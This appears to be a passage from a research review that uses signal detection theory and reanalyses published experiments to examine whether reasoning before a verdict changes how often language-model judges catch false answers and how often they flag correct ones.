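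These models were answering questions, not judging answers. If a judge recalled a false fact that contradicted a correct answer, it would raise a false alarm. If that happened for 5% of correct answers in the example, F would be about 7% instead of 2%, higher than for the direct verdict. Under the recall account, reasoning should therefore raise C but could raise or lower F. Kadotani and colleagues suspect that wrongly recalled knowledge explains why their flags became slightly less precise with reasoning. They also found a higher catch rate for facts about subjects with more Wikipedia page views (rank correlation 0.57 across 20 groups of facts). This fits the recall account, though a direct verdict would probably also do better on well-known subjects.

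Written reasoning might help even if nothing in it is relevant. Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original reasoning. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. Some of the gain from reasoning must therefore come from the extra computation. Recalling related facts improved accuracy further. For example, the model could not name the tenth king of Nepal directly, but did so after listing the first nine.

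The gain from reasoning could be smaller in judging, because the judge is given a proposed answer. In Calderon and colleagues' tests, models struggled with questions that reversed the order of the original passage, but were no worse at picking the answers to those questions from a list. A model giving a direct verdict may therefore already draw on facts it could not have produced unaided. Models that reason by default may also gain little from being told to do so. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), adding "think step by step" raised GPT-OSS-20B's factual recall by only 1.1 points on one set of questions and 1.3 on another.

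### Checking part by part

In the Paul Mounsey example, the model flagged the whole sentence because one of its two parts was false. *Reasoning-CV* (2025) describes earlier fact-checking systems that follow the same rule, counting a claim as true only if all of its parts are true.

Suppose that a correct answer has k parts and the judge raises a false alarm on each with probability e, independently of the others. The judge accepts the answer only if every part passes, so

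F = 1 − (1 − e)<sup>k</sup>

If a correct answer is checked in four parts, each with an independent 3% chance of a false alarm, F is about 11.5%. With ten parts it is about 26%. Without independence, F for four parts could be at most 4 × 3% = 12%, and it would be lower than 11.5% if the false alarms tended to fall on the same answers.

Now take a wrong answer with one false part, which the judge catches with probability d. The judge accepts the answer only if it misses that part and also passes the others:

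C = 1 − (1 − d)(1 − e)<sup>k−1</sup>

If d is 50%, C is 54%. The extra four points come from answers that the judge flags only because it mistakes a true part for a false one. C rises further if a false part is easier to spot on its own, and there is good reason to expect that. In *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026), a check of whole news summaries caught only 51.7% of the unfaithful ones, because the true claims obscured the false ones. If d were 70%, C would be 73%.

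A judge can flag more answers without discriminating better. When F rises to 11.5%, d must reach about 68% to keep d′ at 1.75. If d is 70%, d′ is 1.80 and c drops from 0.88 to 0.30, so nearly all of the change is in the criterion. *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar rule to other models' proofs, and both of GPT-5-mini's rates rose, C from about 68% to 84% and F from 8% to 14%.

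Splitting an answer can also create errors. "She returned two years later" is easy to check in its original paragraph, but as a separate claim it no longer identifies the person or the date. *Reasoning-CV* points out that after a bad split, even perfect checks of the parts can lead to the wrong verdict. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting helped when each part had its own evidence and was judged reliably. Otherwise, splitting could make no difference or make the results worse.

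### Answering afresh and comparing

A judge could also solve the question again and flag the proposed answer if the new one is different. Let s be the probability that the model reaches the right answer again when the proposed answer is correct, and r the probability that it repeats the same mistake when the proposed answer is wrong. Then

F = 1 − s

C = 1 − r

If s is 0.9 and r is 0.6, F is 10% and C is 40%. Both are worse than with the direct verdict, where F is 4% and C is 50%. d′ falls from 1.75 to 1.03, while c changes only from 0.88 to 0.77.

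The extra reasoning gives a worse verdict here because the comparison ignores anything the model could have noticed about the proposed answer. Both error rates are higher than with the direct verdict whenever s is below 96% and r is above 50%. If the model repeats correct answers more than 96% of the time, or repeats its mistakes less than 50% of the time, at least one of the rates improves.

Shen and Yao (2026), in *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, measured something close to r. They asked two Qwen3 models for a direct answer and then had the same models solve the question with full reasoning. These are the shares of initially wrong answers that came back unchanged:

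| Questions | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-Next-80B |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 26% | 32% |
| DetectBench (finding evidence in a text) | 36% | 35% |
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 62% | 59% |

A judge that followed the compare-and-flag rule would catch between 38% and 74% of these errors, including cases where the second answer is also wrong but differs from the first. The value of r would probably be higher if the first answer had also come from full reasoning, because the second attempt would then repeat the same procedure.

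Models repeat some errors every time they answer a question. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) sampled 15 further answers to each question that a model had got wrong, and called the error self-consistent if all 15 had the same meaning as the original. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. As models improve, the average r among their remaining errors should therefore rise, and the catch rate from answering afresh should fall.

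Tan and colleagues also compared two ways of detecting these natural errors in four models on two question sets. The first measured how much the sampled answers disagreed, which is close to answering the question again many times. The second was P(True), the direct verdict expressed as a probability.

| AUROC | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between samples | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
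| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |

Disagreement between samples detected errors that vary better than P(True) did in all eight comparisons, but it did worse than P(True) on self-consistent errors in seven of eight. This weakness is partly a matter of definition, because self-consistent errors are those on which samples agree. But P(True) also did worse on self-consistent errors than on errors that vary, so asking the model for a direct verdict does not solve this problem.

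A judge that reasons before its verdict should catch another model's mistakes more easily than its own, because it is less likely to repeat them. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error.

It's not clear how often models judge an answer by solving the question themselves and comparing, unless told to. *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes a prompt that gives the judge its own earlier answer as a reference, and warns that a wrong reference can lead the judge to flag a correct answer. With an ordinary step-by-step prompt, whether a judge could answer a question was only weakly related to whether it judged another model's answer correctly. The relationship would be stronger if judges normally compared the answer with their own.

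### Arguing for the answer

Reasoning could also defend the proposed answer. Suppose it talks the judge out of a share a of the flags it would have raised, equally often for correct and wrong answers. Then both rates shrink by the same factor:

new F = (1 − a)F

new C = (1 − a)C

If the judge drops 40% of its flags on both correct and wrong answers, the share of correct answers it flags (F) falls from 4% to 2.4%, and the share of wrong answers it catches (C) falls from 50% to 30%. The criterion c rises from 0.88 to 1.25, and the sensitivity d′ falls to 1.45. Precision stays the same because F and C fall in the same proportion. If few of the answers are wrong, the judge's accuracy may improve.

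*Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) separates two ways a prior belief could have this effect. It could influence the reasoning the model writes, or the conclusion the model draws from that reasoning. In a judge, the first would produce a one-sided case for the answer, and the second could produce "yes, the answer is correct" after reasoning that had found a mistake.

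Shen and Yao tested how Qwen3-8B chooses between an answer it held partway through its reasoning and a different one it gave at the end. It chose the final answer more than 95% of the time, though the answers were unlabelled and their order was balanced. When only the earlier answer was right, the model chose it in 0% of cases on MuSR and 6.7% on MMLU-Pro, and it was almost completely certain of its wrong choices. This shows that the model strongly favoured the answer it had reasoned its way to, but choosing between two answers is a different task from accepting or flagging one.

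Longer reasoning does not always strengthen an existing belief. *DERELAB* (2026) tested whether models revise a conclusion when new information conflicts with it, and found confirmation bias in 17 of 19 combinations of model and reasoning type. But Qwen3-32B with extended thinking showed almost no confirmation bias on problems with default rules, which hold unless there is an exception.

A judge can also defend the answer while solving the question again. Shen and Yao argue that seeing a candidate answer makes a solver more likely to reach it, whether or not it is right. That would raise both s and r. If this effect removed half of the disagreements in the earlier example, F would fall from 10% to 5% and C from 40% to 20%.

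### Learning to detect errors from true statements alone

All four accounts assume the model has some way of recognising an error. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, asked whether a detector could learn to do this from correct statements only.

The paper starts with a list of possible worlds, each defined by the statements that are true in it. One of these is the actual world, but the detector isn't told which. It receives the true statements one at a time, possibly with repeats, and every true statement turns up eventually. It can also check whether a language model would produce any given statement. After each step it guesses whether the model ever produces a falsehood. The detector succeeds if its guesses are always right from some point on.

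A small example shows why this can fail. The statements are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the true ones could be any finite set of them or all of them. The model produces every statement. An adversary shows the detector only true statements, starting with statement 1 over and over. That may be the only true statement, so the detector must eventually guess that the model hallucinates. The adversary then shows statement 2 until the detector makes the same guess again, then statement 3, and so on. Every statement eventually appears, so all of them are true and the model never hallucinates, but the detector has guessed infinitely many times that it does.

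Mark Gold showed in 1967 that a learner cannot identify the right set in collections like this from positive examples. *Why Code, Why Now* (2026) attributes the problem to one-sided evidence, since true statements never correct a belief that is too broad. Karbasi and colleagues prove that detection is possible exactly when the detector could identify the actual world. One half of the proof uses a detector to find that world. From a list of possible worlds, they discard any that lacks a statement already shown, then run the detector on each remaining world as if it were a model's output. The detector eventually rejects worlds containing statements that are false in the actual world, and the first world on the list to pass both tests is then the actual one.

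Dana Angluin showed in 1980 that this is possible exactly when each world has a finite "fingerprint" of true statements that rules out every smaller world inside it. Few collections of worlds meet this condition. *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* (2026) notes that even the regular languages, a simple class in computer science, do not.

Labelled errors remove the obstacle. If every possible statement eventually arrives with a label of true or false, the detector will receive any false statement that the model would produce. But the labels must cover the relevant errors. In *Flood and Harvest* (2026), which applies similar theory to generating mathematics, a checker does not remove the limit if it supplies negative examples only outside a wider set, and none in the grey zone.

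This result gives no values for C or F, because it concerns whether a model makes any errors at all. Real language models also learn from text that contains corrections, and often from feedback on their mistakes. The detector in the proof fails even with unlimited time and computation, so reasoning for longer before the verdict cannot replace information that the judge never received.

### Linking errors in generating to errors in judging

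Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, connect the errors a model produces with the errors it would make as a judge. They consider a base model, which has learned only to predict text, and a set of plausible statements. V is the set of valid statements and E the set of errors, with |V| and |E| for their sizes. To use the model as a judge, they accept a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E| and flag it otherwise. Half of the test statements are valid ones drawn from the same distribution as the training data, and half are errors picked at random. They prove that

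generation error rate ≥ 2 × judging error rate − |V|/|E| − δ

Here δ is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to the accepted statements and their true share of the training distribution. Ordinary pretraining tends to keep it small. Because the test is an even mix, the judging error rate is the average of F and 1 − C, so the same bound can be written as

generation error rate ≥ F + (1 − C) − |V|/|E| − δ

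The missed errors contribute 1 − C, because each error the judge accepts has a probability above 1/|E| of being produced. The false alarms contribute F. If δ is small, the model gives the flagged statements a total probability of about F, as the training distribution does. Valid statements account for at most |V|/|E| of this, since each flagged one has a probability of at most 1/|E|, and errors make up the rest. With an F of 10% and a C of 85%, the model would produce errors at least 25% of the time, less the two small terms δ and |V|/|E|.

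The judge here is a threshold on probability, with no prompt and no reasoning, and the errors are random. A model gives its own errors a fairly high probability, so this judge would miss more of them than of random errors. The judge's error rates therefore don't predict how well a model judges its own answers.

Reasoning before the verdict can't supply a fact that the model never learned. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model that has barely seen them can only guess. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear just once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that later training may not stop the guessing, because accuracy-based tests reward it.

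Other errors happen because the model uses a poor method. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", but the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled out the word and found one. A judge that also spelled out the word could catch the mistake reliably. Reasoning should therefore help most when the model can work out or retrieve the answer, and least when it doesn't have the fact.

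### Predictions

C and F alone may not be enough to identify what a judge is doing. Recalling facts, a few of them false, raises C a lot and F somewhat, and so does checking an answer part by part. Effects can also cancel out. If a model checked half of its answers part by part and argued in favor of the other half, the example rates would average to a C of 51% and an F of 7%, close to the rates for the direct verdict. The last column therefore gives a further prediction for each account.

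| Account | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c | Further prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict, for comparison | 50% | 4% | 1.75 | 0.88 | |
| Recalling knowledge | Rises, to 75% | Falls to 2% if the recalled facts are true; can rise if some are false | 2.73 with true facts | 0.69 with true facts | Helps most with facts that the model has stored but cannot produce at once |
| Checking part by part | Rises, to 73% | Rises, to 11.5% | 1.80 | 0.30 | False alarms increase with the number of parts |
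| Answering afresh and comparing | 1 − r, here falls to 40% | 1 − s, here rises to 10% | 1.03 | 0.77 | Catches fewer of the errors that the model repeats, and more of other models' errors |
| Arguing for the answer | Falls, to 30% | Falls, to 2.4% | 1.45 | 1.25 | Flags become rarer but stay about as precise |

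## Experiments that compare prompts on the same material

Kadotani and colleagues had each of three models judge the same sentences with and without reasoning. Each model judged its own paraphrases of Wikipedia facts, along with false versions it wrote on request. GPT-3.5 Turbo judged 26,803 of each kind.

The reasoning-first prompt added "Let's think step by step" to the direct question. Both prompts included ten worked examples. Those in the reasoning-first prompt presumably contained reasoning, so the model may have learned a particular way of checking from them.

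### Reasoning before the verdict

With reasoning, GPT-3.5 Turbo's catch rate rose from 21.9% to 58.2% and its accuracy from 59.0% to 73.5%. The paper doesn't give false-alarm rates, but they follow from the catch rate and the precision of the flags. Half of the sentences are false, so the error-share term in the formula for F equals 1, and with reasoning

F = 0.582 × (1 − 0.838) / 0.838 ≈ 0.112

The same calculation for the direct verdict, whose flags were 85.1% precise, gives 3.8%. Here are the results for both OpenAI models:

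| Model | Verdict | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Direct | 21.9% | 3.8% | 1.0 | 1.3 | 59.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Reasoning-first | 58.2% | 11.2% | 1.4 | 0.5 | 73.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Direct | 23.3% | 3.5% | 1.1 | 1.3 | 59.9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Reasoning-first | 58.4% | 10.4% | 1.5 | 0.5 | 74.0% |

Reasoning made both models better at telling true sentences from false ones, and also much more inclined to flag them. If signal detection theory fits, GPT-3.5 Turbo would have caught about 41% of the false sentences had its d′ stayed the same while its F rose to 11.2%. On that estimate, slightly more than half of the rise in its catch rate came from flagging more freely, and the rest from better discrimination. The guessing model leads to a similar conclusion. It estimates that the share of sentences GPT-3.5 Turbo could judge without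 guessing rose from 18% to 47%, and that its chance of flagging a sentence when guessing rose from 5% to 21%.

GPT-3.5 Turbo flagged about 1,000 true sentences without reasoning and about 3,000 with it. Correct flags also rose, from about 5,900 to about 15,600, so precision fell only from 85.1% to 83.8%. Kadotani and colleagues describe this as a slight drop in precision, which understates the increase in false flags.

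With the same two pairs of rates, reasoning raises accuracy only if more than about 17% of the sentences are false. If 5% were false, reasoning would lower accuracy from 92.5% to 87.2%.

Llama 3.1 70B, which judged a smaller sample, followed a different pattern. Its catch rate rose from 52.4% to 68.5% and its precision from 84.8% to 89.2%, so its false-alarm rate seems to have fallen. This holds for any mix of true and false sentences, as long as the mix was the same for both prompts. The size of the fall is unclear because the reported accuracies don't fit an even mix. The direct verdict's catch rate and precision would give an accuracy of 71.5% on an even mix, but the reported figure is 68.6%.

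Llama's results fit the recall account's prediction for when the recalled facts are true. The OpenAI models' results fit recall with some false facts, part-by-part checking, or both. Arguing for the answer would have lowered the catch rate, so it can't have been the main effect in any of the three models. A separate test gives some further support for recall. GPT-3.5 Turbo filled in the missing key phrase of each sentence ten times, and its catch rate was higher for sentences where it filled in the right phrase more often.

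One of GPT-3.5 Turbo's false alarms shows how checking a sentence in parts can go wrong. The sentence said that Dodge made the Dodge Nitro, a compact SUV, from the 2007 to the 2012 model year. The model marked the description of the car as correct but gave the production dates as 2006 to 2011, and so flagged the whole sentence. Kadotani and colleagues attribute the error to misinformation in the training data, citing a web page that says production of the 2007 model began in 2006 and ended in 2011. But the two sets of dates are compatible, because carmakers often start building a model the year before its model year. The model seems to have recalled correct dates and wrongly treated them as a contradiction. The dates were probably also irrelevant, since the sentence appears to have been built around the manufacturer's name, and a prompt for a direct verdict might never have led the model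 to check them.

Problems with the labels are too small to explain the rise in false alarms. In hand-checked samples of 100, the labels were correct for 99% of the sentences marked true and 99% of those marked false. The researchers also counted replies such as "unclear" as flags, but these made up at most 1% of all outputs.

### Topics the model knows less about

The effect of reasoning varied by topic. On geography and companies, GPT-3.5 Turbo's catch rate rose from 40% to 80%, while its false-alarm rate rose from about 2% to 8%. On people and entertainment, where Kadotani and colleagues think the model has the least knowledge, the catch rate rose from 9% to 32%.

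For people and entertainment, precision fell from 69.3% to 26.7%, which implies that the false-alarm rate rose from about 4% to about 88%. Accuracy fell from 52.5% to 22.0%. If these figures are right, reasoning led the model to flag nearly nine in ten true sentences but fewer than one in three false ones.

The result is hard to believe, and the paper does not discuss it. A judge that knew nothing about these topics would flag true and false sentences about equally often, whereas this one would have to tell them apart fairly well and then reverse its verdicts. A misprint in a single number can't explain this, because the printed precision, accuracy and F1 agree with one another. Someone may have swapped the counts of accepted and flagged true sentences when preparing the table. Undoing such a swap would give a false-alarm rate of 12%, a precision of 73% and an accuracy of 60%, much closer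 to the model's overall results. That is only a guess, though, and without the underlying counts it isn't possible to say how reasoning affected false alarms on these topics.

### Comparisons that report a combined score

*HaluEval* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) was an early report that adding reasoning steps can help language models recognise hallucinations. The researchers used ChatGPT to create 30,000 false samples, divided equally between answers to questions, replies in a dialogue and summaries. For each sample, ChatGPT wrote two versions and picked the more plausible one. For example, one question asked for the political party of the man who opened the Royal Spa Centre in 1972. The right answer was "Conservative", and ChatGPT's false answer was "Labour Party".

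The models then judged either the true or the false version of each sample, chosen at random. Without added reasoning, ChatGPT was 62.6% accurate on answers, 72.4% on dialogue and 58.5% on summaries. With an even mix of true and false samples, doubling the accuracy and subtracting 1 gives the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate, so the gaps between the two rates were about 25, 45 and 17 points. Higher accuracy would mean a wider gap, but it would not show which rate had changed. Not every addition to the prompt helped, and showing models a true sample alongside the false one made their verdicts worse.

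HaluEval also includes natural errors, in 5,000 replies that ChatGPT gave to ordinary user requests. Human labellers found hallucinations in 977 of them, or 19.5%, so accepting every reply would have been 80.5% accurate. ChatGPT's verdicts on these replies were 79.4% accurate, slightly below that baseline but well above its 62.6% on planted errors. Two older OpenAI models scored 80.4%, so they may have accepted nearly everything. Vicuna, a small open model, scored 19.5%, the same as it would get by flagging everything.

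In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested five Qwen3 models on English and Chinese passages, with the models' built-in reasoning switched on and off. Language models from several families had planted the errors, so this is not a test of self-judgement. With reasoning on, the Qwen3 models were better on average at locating and correcting the altered details.

In one published example, a passage said that Samsung's TV service was integrated with the webOS operating system. With reasoning, the model identified webOS as LG's system and Tizen as Samsung's, and caught the error. In another, reasoning removed a false alarm about the director of a 2014 crime film. These examples don't show how often reasoning improves either verdict.

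The scoring makes it difficult to work out the two rates. Models could answer "uncertain", which earned half a point towards accuracy. On descriptions of invented people and things, Qiu and colleagues report that reasoning raised recall and made "uncertain" answers rarer. But their recall figures appear to count "uncertain" as half a correct detection. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, has a recall of 53.4% on the English descriptions even though it answered "uncertain" for 93.2% of them. Under this scoring, a model that switches from "uncertain" to "hallucinated" gains recall even if it has no new information about the case.

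A model may also have high recall on invented entities just because it flags readily. Qwen3-8B's recall on invented English entities was 95.9%, but on real English passages, half of which had been altered, its accuracy was 53.8%, barely better than chance.

Giving the models web search results generally helped more than reasoning did. This fits the idea that reasoning can only draw on facts the model already has.

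### Giving the judge its own answer

A prompt can also push the judge towards a particular method. Lin and colleagues had 11 models judge answers from three weaker ones. Both of their prompts told the judge to solve the question step by step before its verdict, but one also included, as a reference, an answer the judge had given earlier to the same question. The reference encouraged the judge to answer afresh and compare.

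When a judge strictly compares each answer to a multiple-choice question with its own, it catches every wrong answer and accepts every correct one if its own answer is right. If its own answer is wrong, it flags every correct answer and accepts any wrong answer that repeats its mistake.

The results on the MMLU-Pro exam followed this pattern. When the judge's own answer had been right, its score on other models' wrong answers rose from 0.46–0.75 to 0.78–0.97, depending on the judge. Its verdicts got worse when its own answer had been wrong.

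Lin and colleagues call these scores F1 in the text but accuracy in the figure captions. The catch rate rose substantially either way, from 46–75% to 78–97% if the scores are accuracies, and from 30–60% to 64–94% if they are F1 scores with flagging as the positive class.

This method therefore depends on the judge's own answers being correct. On MMLU-Pro, the method beat the ordinary reasoning prompt when the judge could answer more than about half of the questions correctly. The researchers expect that threshold to differ between datasets.

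With the ordinary prompt and no reference, Lin and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 405B had an F1 of 88.8% on MMLU-Pro questions it had answered correctly and 32.7% on those it had got wrong. This gap doesn't by itself show that judges are much better on questions they can answer, because F1 depends on the share of answers that are wrong, and weaker models usually also fail the questions that a strong judge gets wrong. With acceptance as the positive class, as here, a judge with a catch rate of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 10% would have an F1 of 0.89 if 80% of the answers were correct, but 0.46 if only 20% were. Lin and colleagues recognised this problem and then separated correct answers from wrong ones.

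### Asking for stricter verdicts

Judges are still lenient when they reason before giving a verdict. With the ordinary reasoning prompt on MMLU-Pro, the share of answers that each of Lin and colleagues' 11 judges accepted was 11 to 22 percentage points higher than the share that was correct. In every 100 answers, they therefore wrongly accepted 11 to 22 more than they wrongly rejected.

Zhang and colleagues found the same tendency in Chinese, although they did not compare prompts. Most of the 16 models they tested accepted another model's false answers more often than they flagged its correct ones. Llama 3.1 70B was one of the few exceptions.

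Fernandes, Dobins and colleagues (2024), in *PublicHearingBR*, tested whether asking for stricter verdicts helps, using summaries of public hearings in Brazil's Chamber of Deputies. ChatGPT had extracted 4,238 opinions from 206 transcripts, which average 18,000 words. For each opinion, a search system found the four closest passages in that person's speeches, and a consultant from the Chamber decided whether those passages supported it. The passages did not support 504 of the opinions (11.9%). These errors arose naturally, and two of the four judge models came from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, but this was not strictly self-judgement.

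Each judge saw an opinion with its four passages under three prompts. The plain prompt asked for an explanation and then a verdict on whether the text fully supported the opinion. The evidence prompt told the judge to list supporting sentences first and make no assumptions. The strict prompt added that the judge should reject the opinion if in doubt. The prompts varied in wording and steps, but all three asked for reasoning before the verdict.

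The d′, c and accuracy figures below are calculated from the published counts:

| Judge | Prompt | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Plain | 67.3% | 4.6% | 2.1 | 0.6 | 92.0% |
| GPT-4o | Evidence | 82.1% | 12.3% | 2.1 | 0.1 | 87.1% |
| GPT-4o | Strict | 90.9% | 21.7% | 2.1 | −0.3 | 79.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Plain | 52.2% | 1.8% | 2.1 | 1.0 | 92.7% |
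| DeepSeek-V3 | Evidence | 66.9% | 4.0% | 2.2 | 0.7 | 92.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Strict | 81.2% | 11.6% | 2.1 | 0.2 | 87.5% |
| Sabiá-3.1 | Plain | 49.4% | 1.5% | 2.1 | 1.1 | 92.6% |
| Sabiá-3.1 | Evidence | 56.2% | 2.3% | 2.1 | 0.9 | 92.7% |
| Sabiá-3.1 | Strict | 58.7% | 2.7% | 2.1 | 0.9 | 92.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | Plain | 64.1% | 1.6% | 2.5 | 0.9 | 94.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | Evidence | 82.3% | 12.3% | 2.1 | 0.1 | 87.0% |
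| GPT-4o mini | Strict | 92.3% | 35.6% | 1.8 | −0.5 | 67.7% |

Stricter wording made GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and the Brazilian model Sabiá-3.1 flag more wrong answers and more correct ones. It left d′ almost unchanged, so it mainly moved the criterion. Even asking the models to list the evidence first didn't noticeably raise d′.

GPT-4o mini is the apparent exception, with d′ falling from 2.5 to 1.8. But this drop may not be a real loss of discrimination. The three results lie close to a single ROC curve if the model's level of suspicion varies about 1.7 times as much among unsupported opinions as among supported ones.

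GPT-4o with the strict prompt is less accurate than accepting every opinion, which would be right 88.1% of the time. Yet only 46 of the 2,968 opinions it accepted (1.5%) were unsupported, compared with 11.9% of all opinions. It also rejected 812 valid opinions, leaving about 14 valid ones per hearing. That could be a good tradeoff for someone writing a news article, who can't use every opinion anyway but must avoid printing false ones.

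The same instruction can also affect models very differently. Switching from the plain prompt to the strict one raised the false-alarm rate by 34 points for GPT-4o mini but by only about one point for Sabiá-3.1. A prompt that balances the two error rates well for one judge may therefore not do so for another.

### Telling the judge which errors to look for

Prompt wording can improve detection if it gives the judge a better idea of what counts as an error. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, studied step-by-step explanations that GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can read images, had written about moral situations shown in a picture and a short text. They planted one of three errors in some explanations: leaving out an essential step, contradicting an earlier step, or inventing a detail. A judge model then looked for errors under three prompts.

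The general prompt asked only whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. The definitions prompt described the three types of error. The omission prompt also told the judge to check whether a necessary premise was missing.

| Prompt | False-alarm rate | Catch rate, omissions | Catch rate, contradictions | Catch rate, inventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 20% | 31% | 75% | 82% |
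| Definitions | 20% | 79% | 98% | 99% |
| Omission | 50% | 90% | 82% | 80% |

Defining the errors in the prompt raised the catch rate for all three types, with no increase in false alarms. The gain was largest for omissions, where d′ rose from about 0.3 to 1.6. The judge probably didn't treat a missing step as a "factual or logical error" until the prompt defined it as one. People seem to find omissions difficult too. When Park and colleagues asked 800 people the general question, the participants caught 39% of omissions, 69% of contradictions and 66% of inventions, and flagged 15.5% of the sound explanations.

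The omission prompt caught 11 percentage points more of the omissions than the definitions prompt did, but it flagged half of the sound explanations. Lowering the threshold for flagging under the definitions prompt would have given a better balance of errors. At that prompt's d′, the judge could have caught 90% of omissions while flagging about 36% of sound explanations.

The omission prompt was worse than the definitions prompt at catching the other two types of error. The catch rate fell from 98% to 82% for contradictions and from 99% to 80% for inventions, while the false-alarm rate rose from 20% to 50%. If the three types were equally common, the overall catch rate would fall from 92% to 84%.

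Some or all of the drop in the catch rate could be mislabelling. The definitions prompt asked the judge to name the type of error, and Park and colleagues suspect that the omission prompt made it report omissions everywhere. If the judge called a contradiction an omission and that was scored as a miss, the catch rate would fall even though the judge had flagged the explanation. The loss on both sides would then be smaller or might not exist.

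The cause was a change in wording, not the addition of reasoning. Of the experiments described here, only the one by Kadotani and colleagues allows a comparison of both rates with and without reasoning, and the catch rate rose with reasoning for all three of its models. Three models are too few to show how often both rates get worse.

Their test was also unlikely to show both error rates getting worse. That can happen when a judge answers again and often repeats the original mistake, but GPT-3.5 Turbo rarely produced the planted falsehoods when it filled in the missing phrases. Reasoning could have a very different effect with natural errors, which models repeat much more often.

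## Experiments that score answers and vary the threshold for flagging

Kadotani and colleagues measured only one point on the threshold curve for each prompt, so we have to make an assumption about the rest of the curve to distinguish better judgement from a greater readiness to flag. Other experiments measure the curve directly by giving each answer a graded score.

### Turning a verdict into a score

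Before a language model writes anything, it gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. At the point where the verdict is due, an experimenter can read the probabilities of both verdicts, whichever one the model would have written. If the question is whether the answer is correct, then

suspicion = p(NO) / [p(YES) + p(NO)]

*Auditing the Judge* (Gulati and Wunder, 2026) measures confidence with the same ratio, but with p(YES) in the numerator. When the model reasons before giving its verdict, the experimenter reads the probabilities after the reasoning ends. The experimenter can instead ask the model to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100, which also works when the probabilities aren't available.

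A yes-or-no verdict is a score with only two values, so most pairs of answers can tie. If each tie counts as half, the verdict's AUROC equals its balanced accuracy.

Even with a finely graded score, AUROC can be a poor guide when someone can review only a fixed share of the answers, starting with the most suspicious. Gulati and Wunder prove that the catch rate, averaged over every review share from 0 to 100%, equals h/2 + (1 − h) × AUROC, where h is the share of answers that are wrong. AUROC therefore gives the catch rate at 80% review as much weight as the catch rate at 5%. In one of their tests on a model's own mathematics answers, two scores had AUROCs too close to tell apart, but at 5% review one caught 9.3 percentage points more of the errors than the other.

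### Higher accuracy, but a lower catch rate at 1% false alarms

Chegini and colleagues compared verdicts given directly with verdicts given after reasoning, at low false-alarm rates. They ran ten judges on HaluBench, a collection of six datasets in which each item has a question, a source text and an answer. Each judge was told to output "PASS" if the text supported the answer and "FAIL" if it didn't. The answers came from the datasets, so the judges were not assessing their own answers.

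Five of the judges were ordinary Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models, and three were models that reason by default. The other two, Lynx-8B and Lynx-70B, are Llama 3 models trained to write out their reasoning when detecting hallucinations. The accuracy column uses the default threshold of 0.5. For the other columns, the researchers adjusted the threshold until F was at most 1% or 15%. Each cell gives the result for the direct verdict, then the result for reasoning first.

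| Judge | Accuracy | C at F = 1% | C at F = 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-1B | 58.0% → 55.4% | 3.0% → 2.1% | 29.3% → 24.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 67.2% → 73.1% | 29.0% → 20.9% | 58.6% → 59.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.7% → 79.1% | 46.1% → 28.2% | 71.4% → 73.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 78.8% → 80.3% | 46.1% → 38.0% | 71.6% → 74.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 81.7% → 83.8% | 51.0% → 32.6% | 76.9% → 79.5% |
| QwQ-32B | 81.4% → 85.8% | 51.8% → 39.2% | 77.4% → 84.8% |
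| K2-Think | 83.1% → 85.7% | 54.4% → 53.3% | 81.5% → 86.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B) | 81.4% → 85.0% | 51.3% → 35.0% | 77.9% → 84.2% |
| Lynx-8B | 71.9% → 83.0% | 46.5% → 35.4% | 71.6% → 77.9% |
| Lynx-70B | 76.4% → 86.5% | 55.9% → 52.7% | 81.9% → 81.1% |

Reasoning raised accuracy for nine of the ten judges, but at F = 1%, where 1% of correct answers are flagged, it lowered the share of wrong answers caught (C) for all ten. At F = 15%, reasoning raised C for eight of them. For those eight, the threshold curves with and without reasoning cross, so whether reasoning gives better verdicts depends on how many false alarms the user can accept.

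Part of the accuracy gain comes from where the default threshold falls. On HaluEval, the largest of the six datasets, reasoning raised Lynx-8B's accuracy from 72.8% to 84.2%, but its AUROC was 90.0% either way. Setting the threshold so that F = 15% gives the direct verdict a C of 79.6% and an accuracy of 82.3%, which is most of the improvement without any reasoning.

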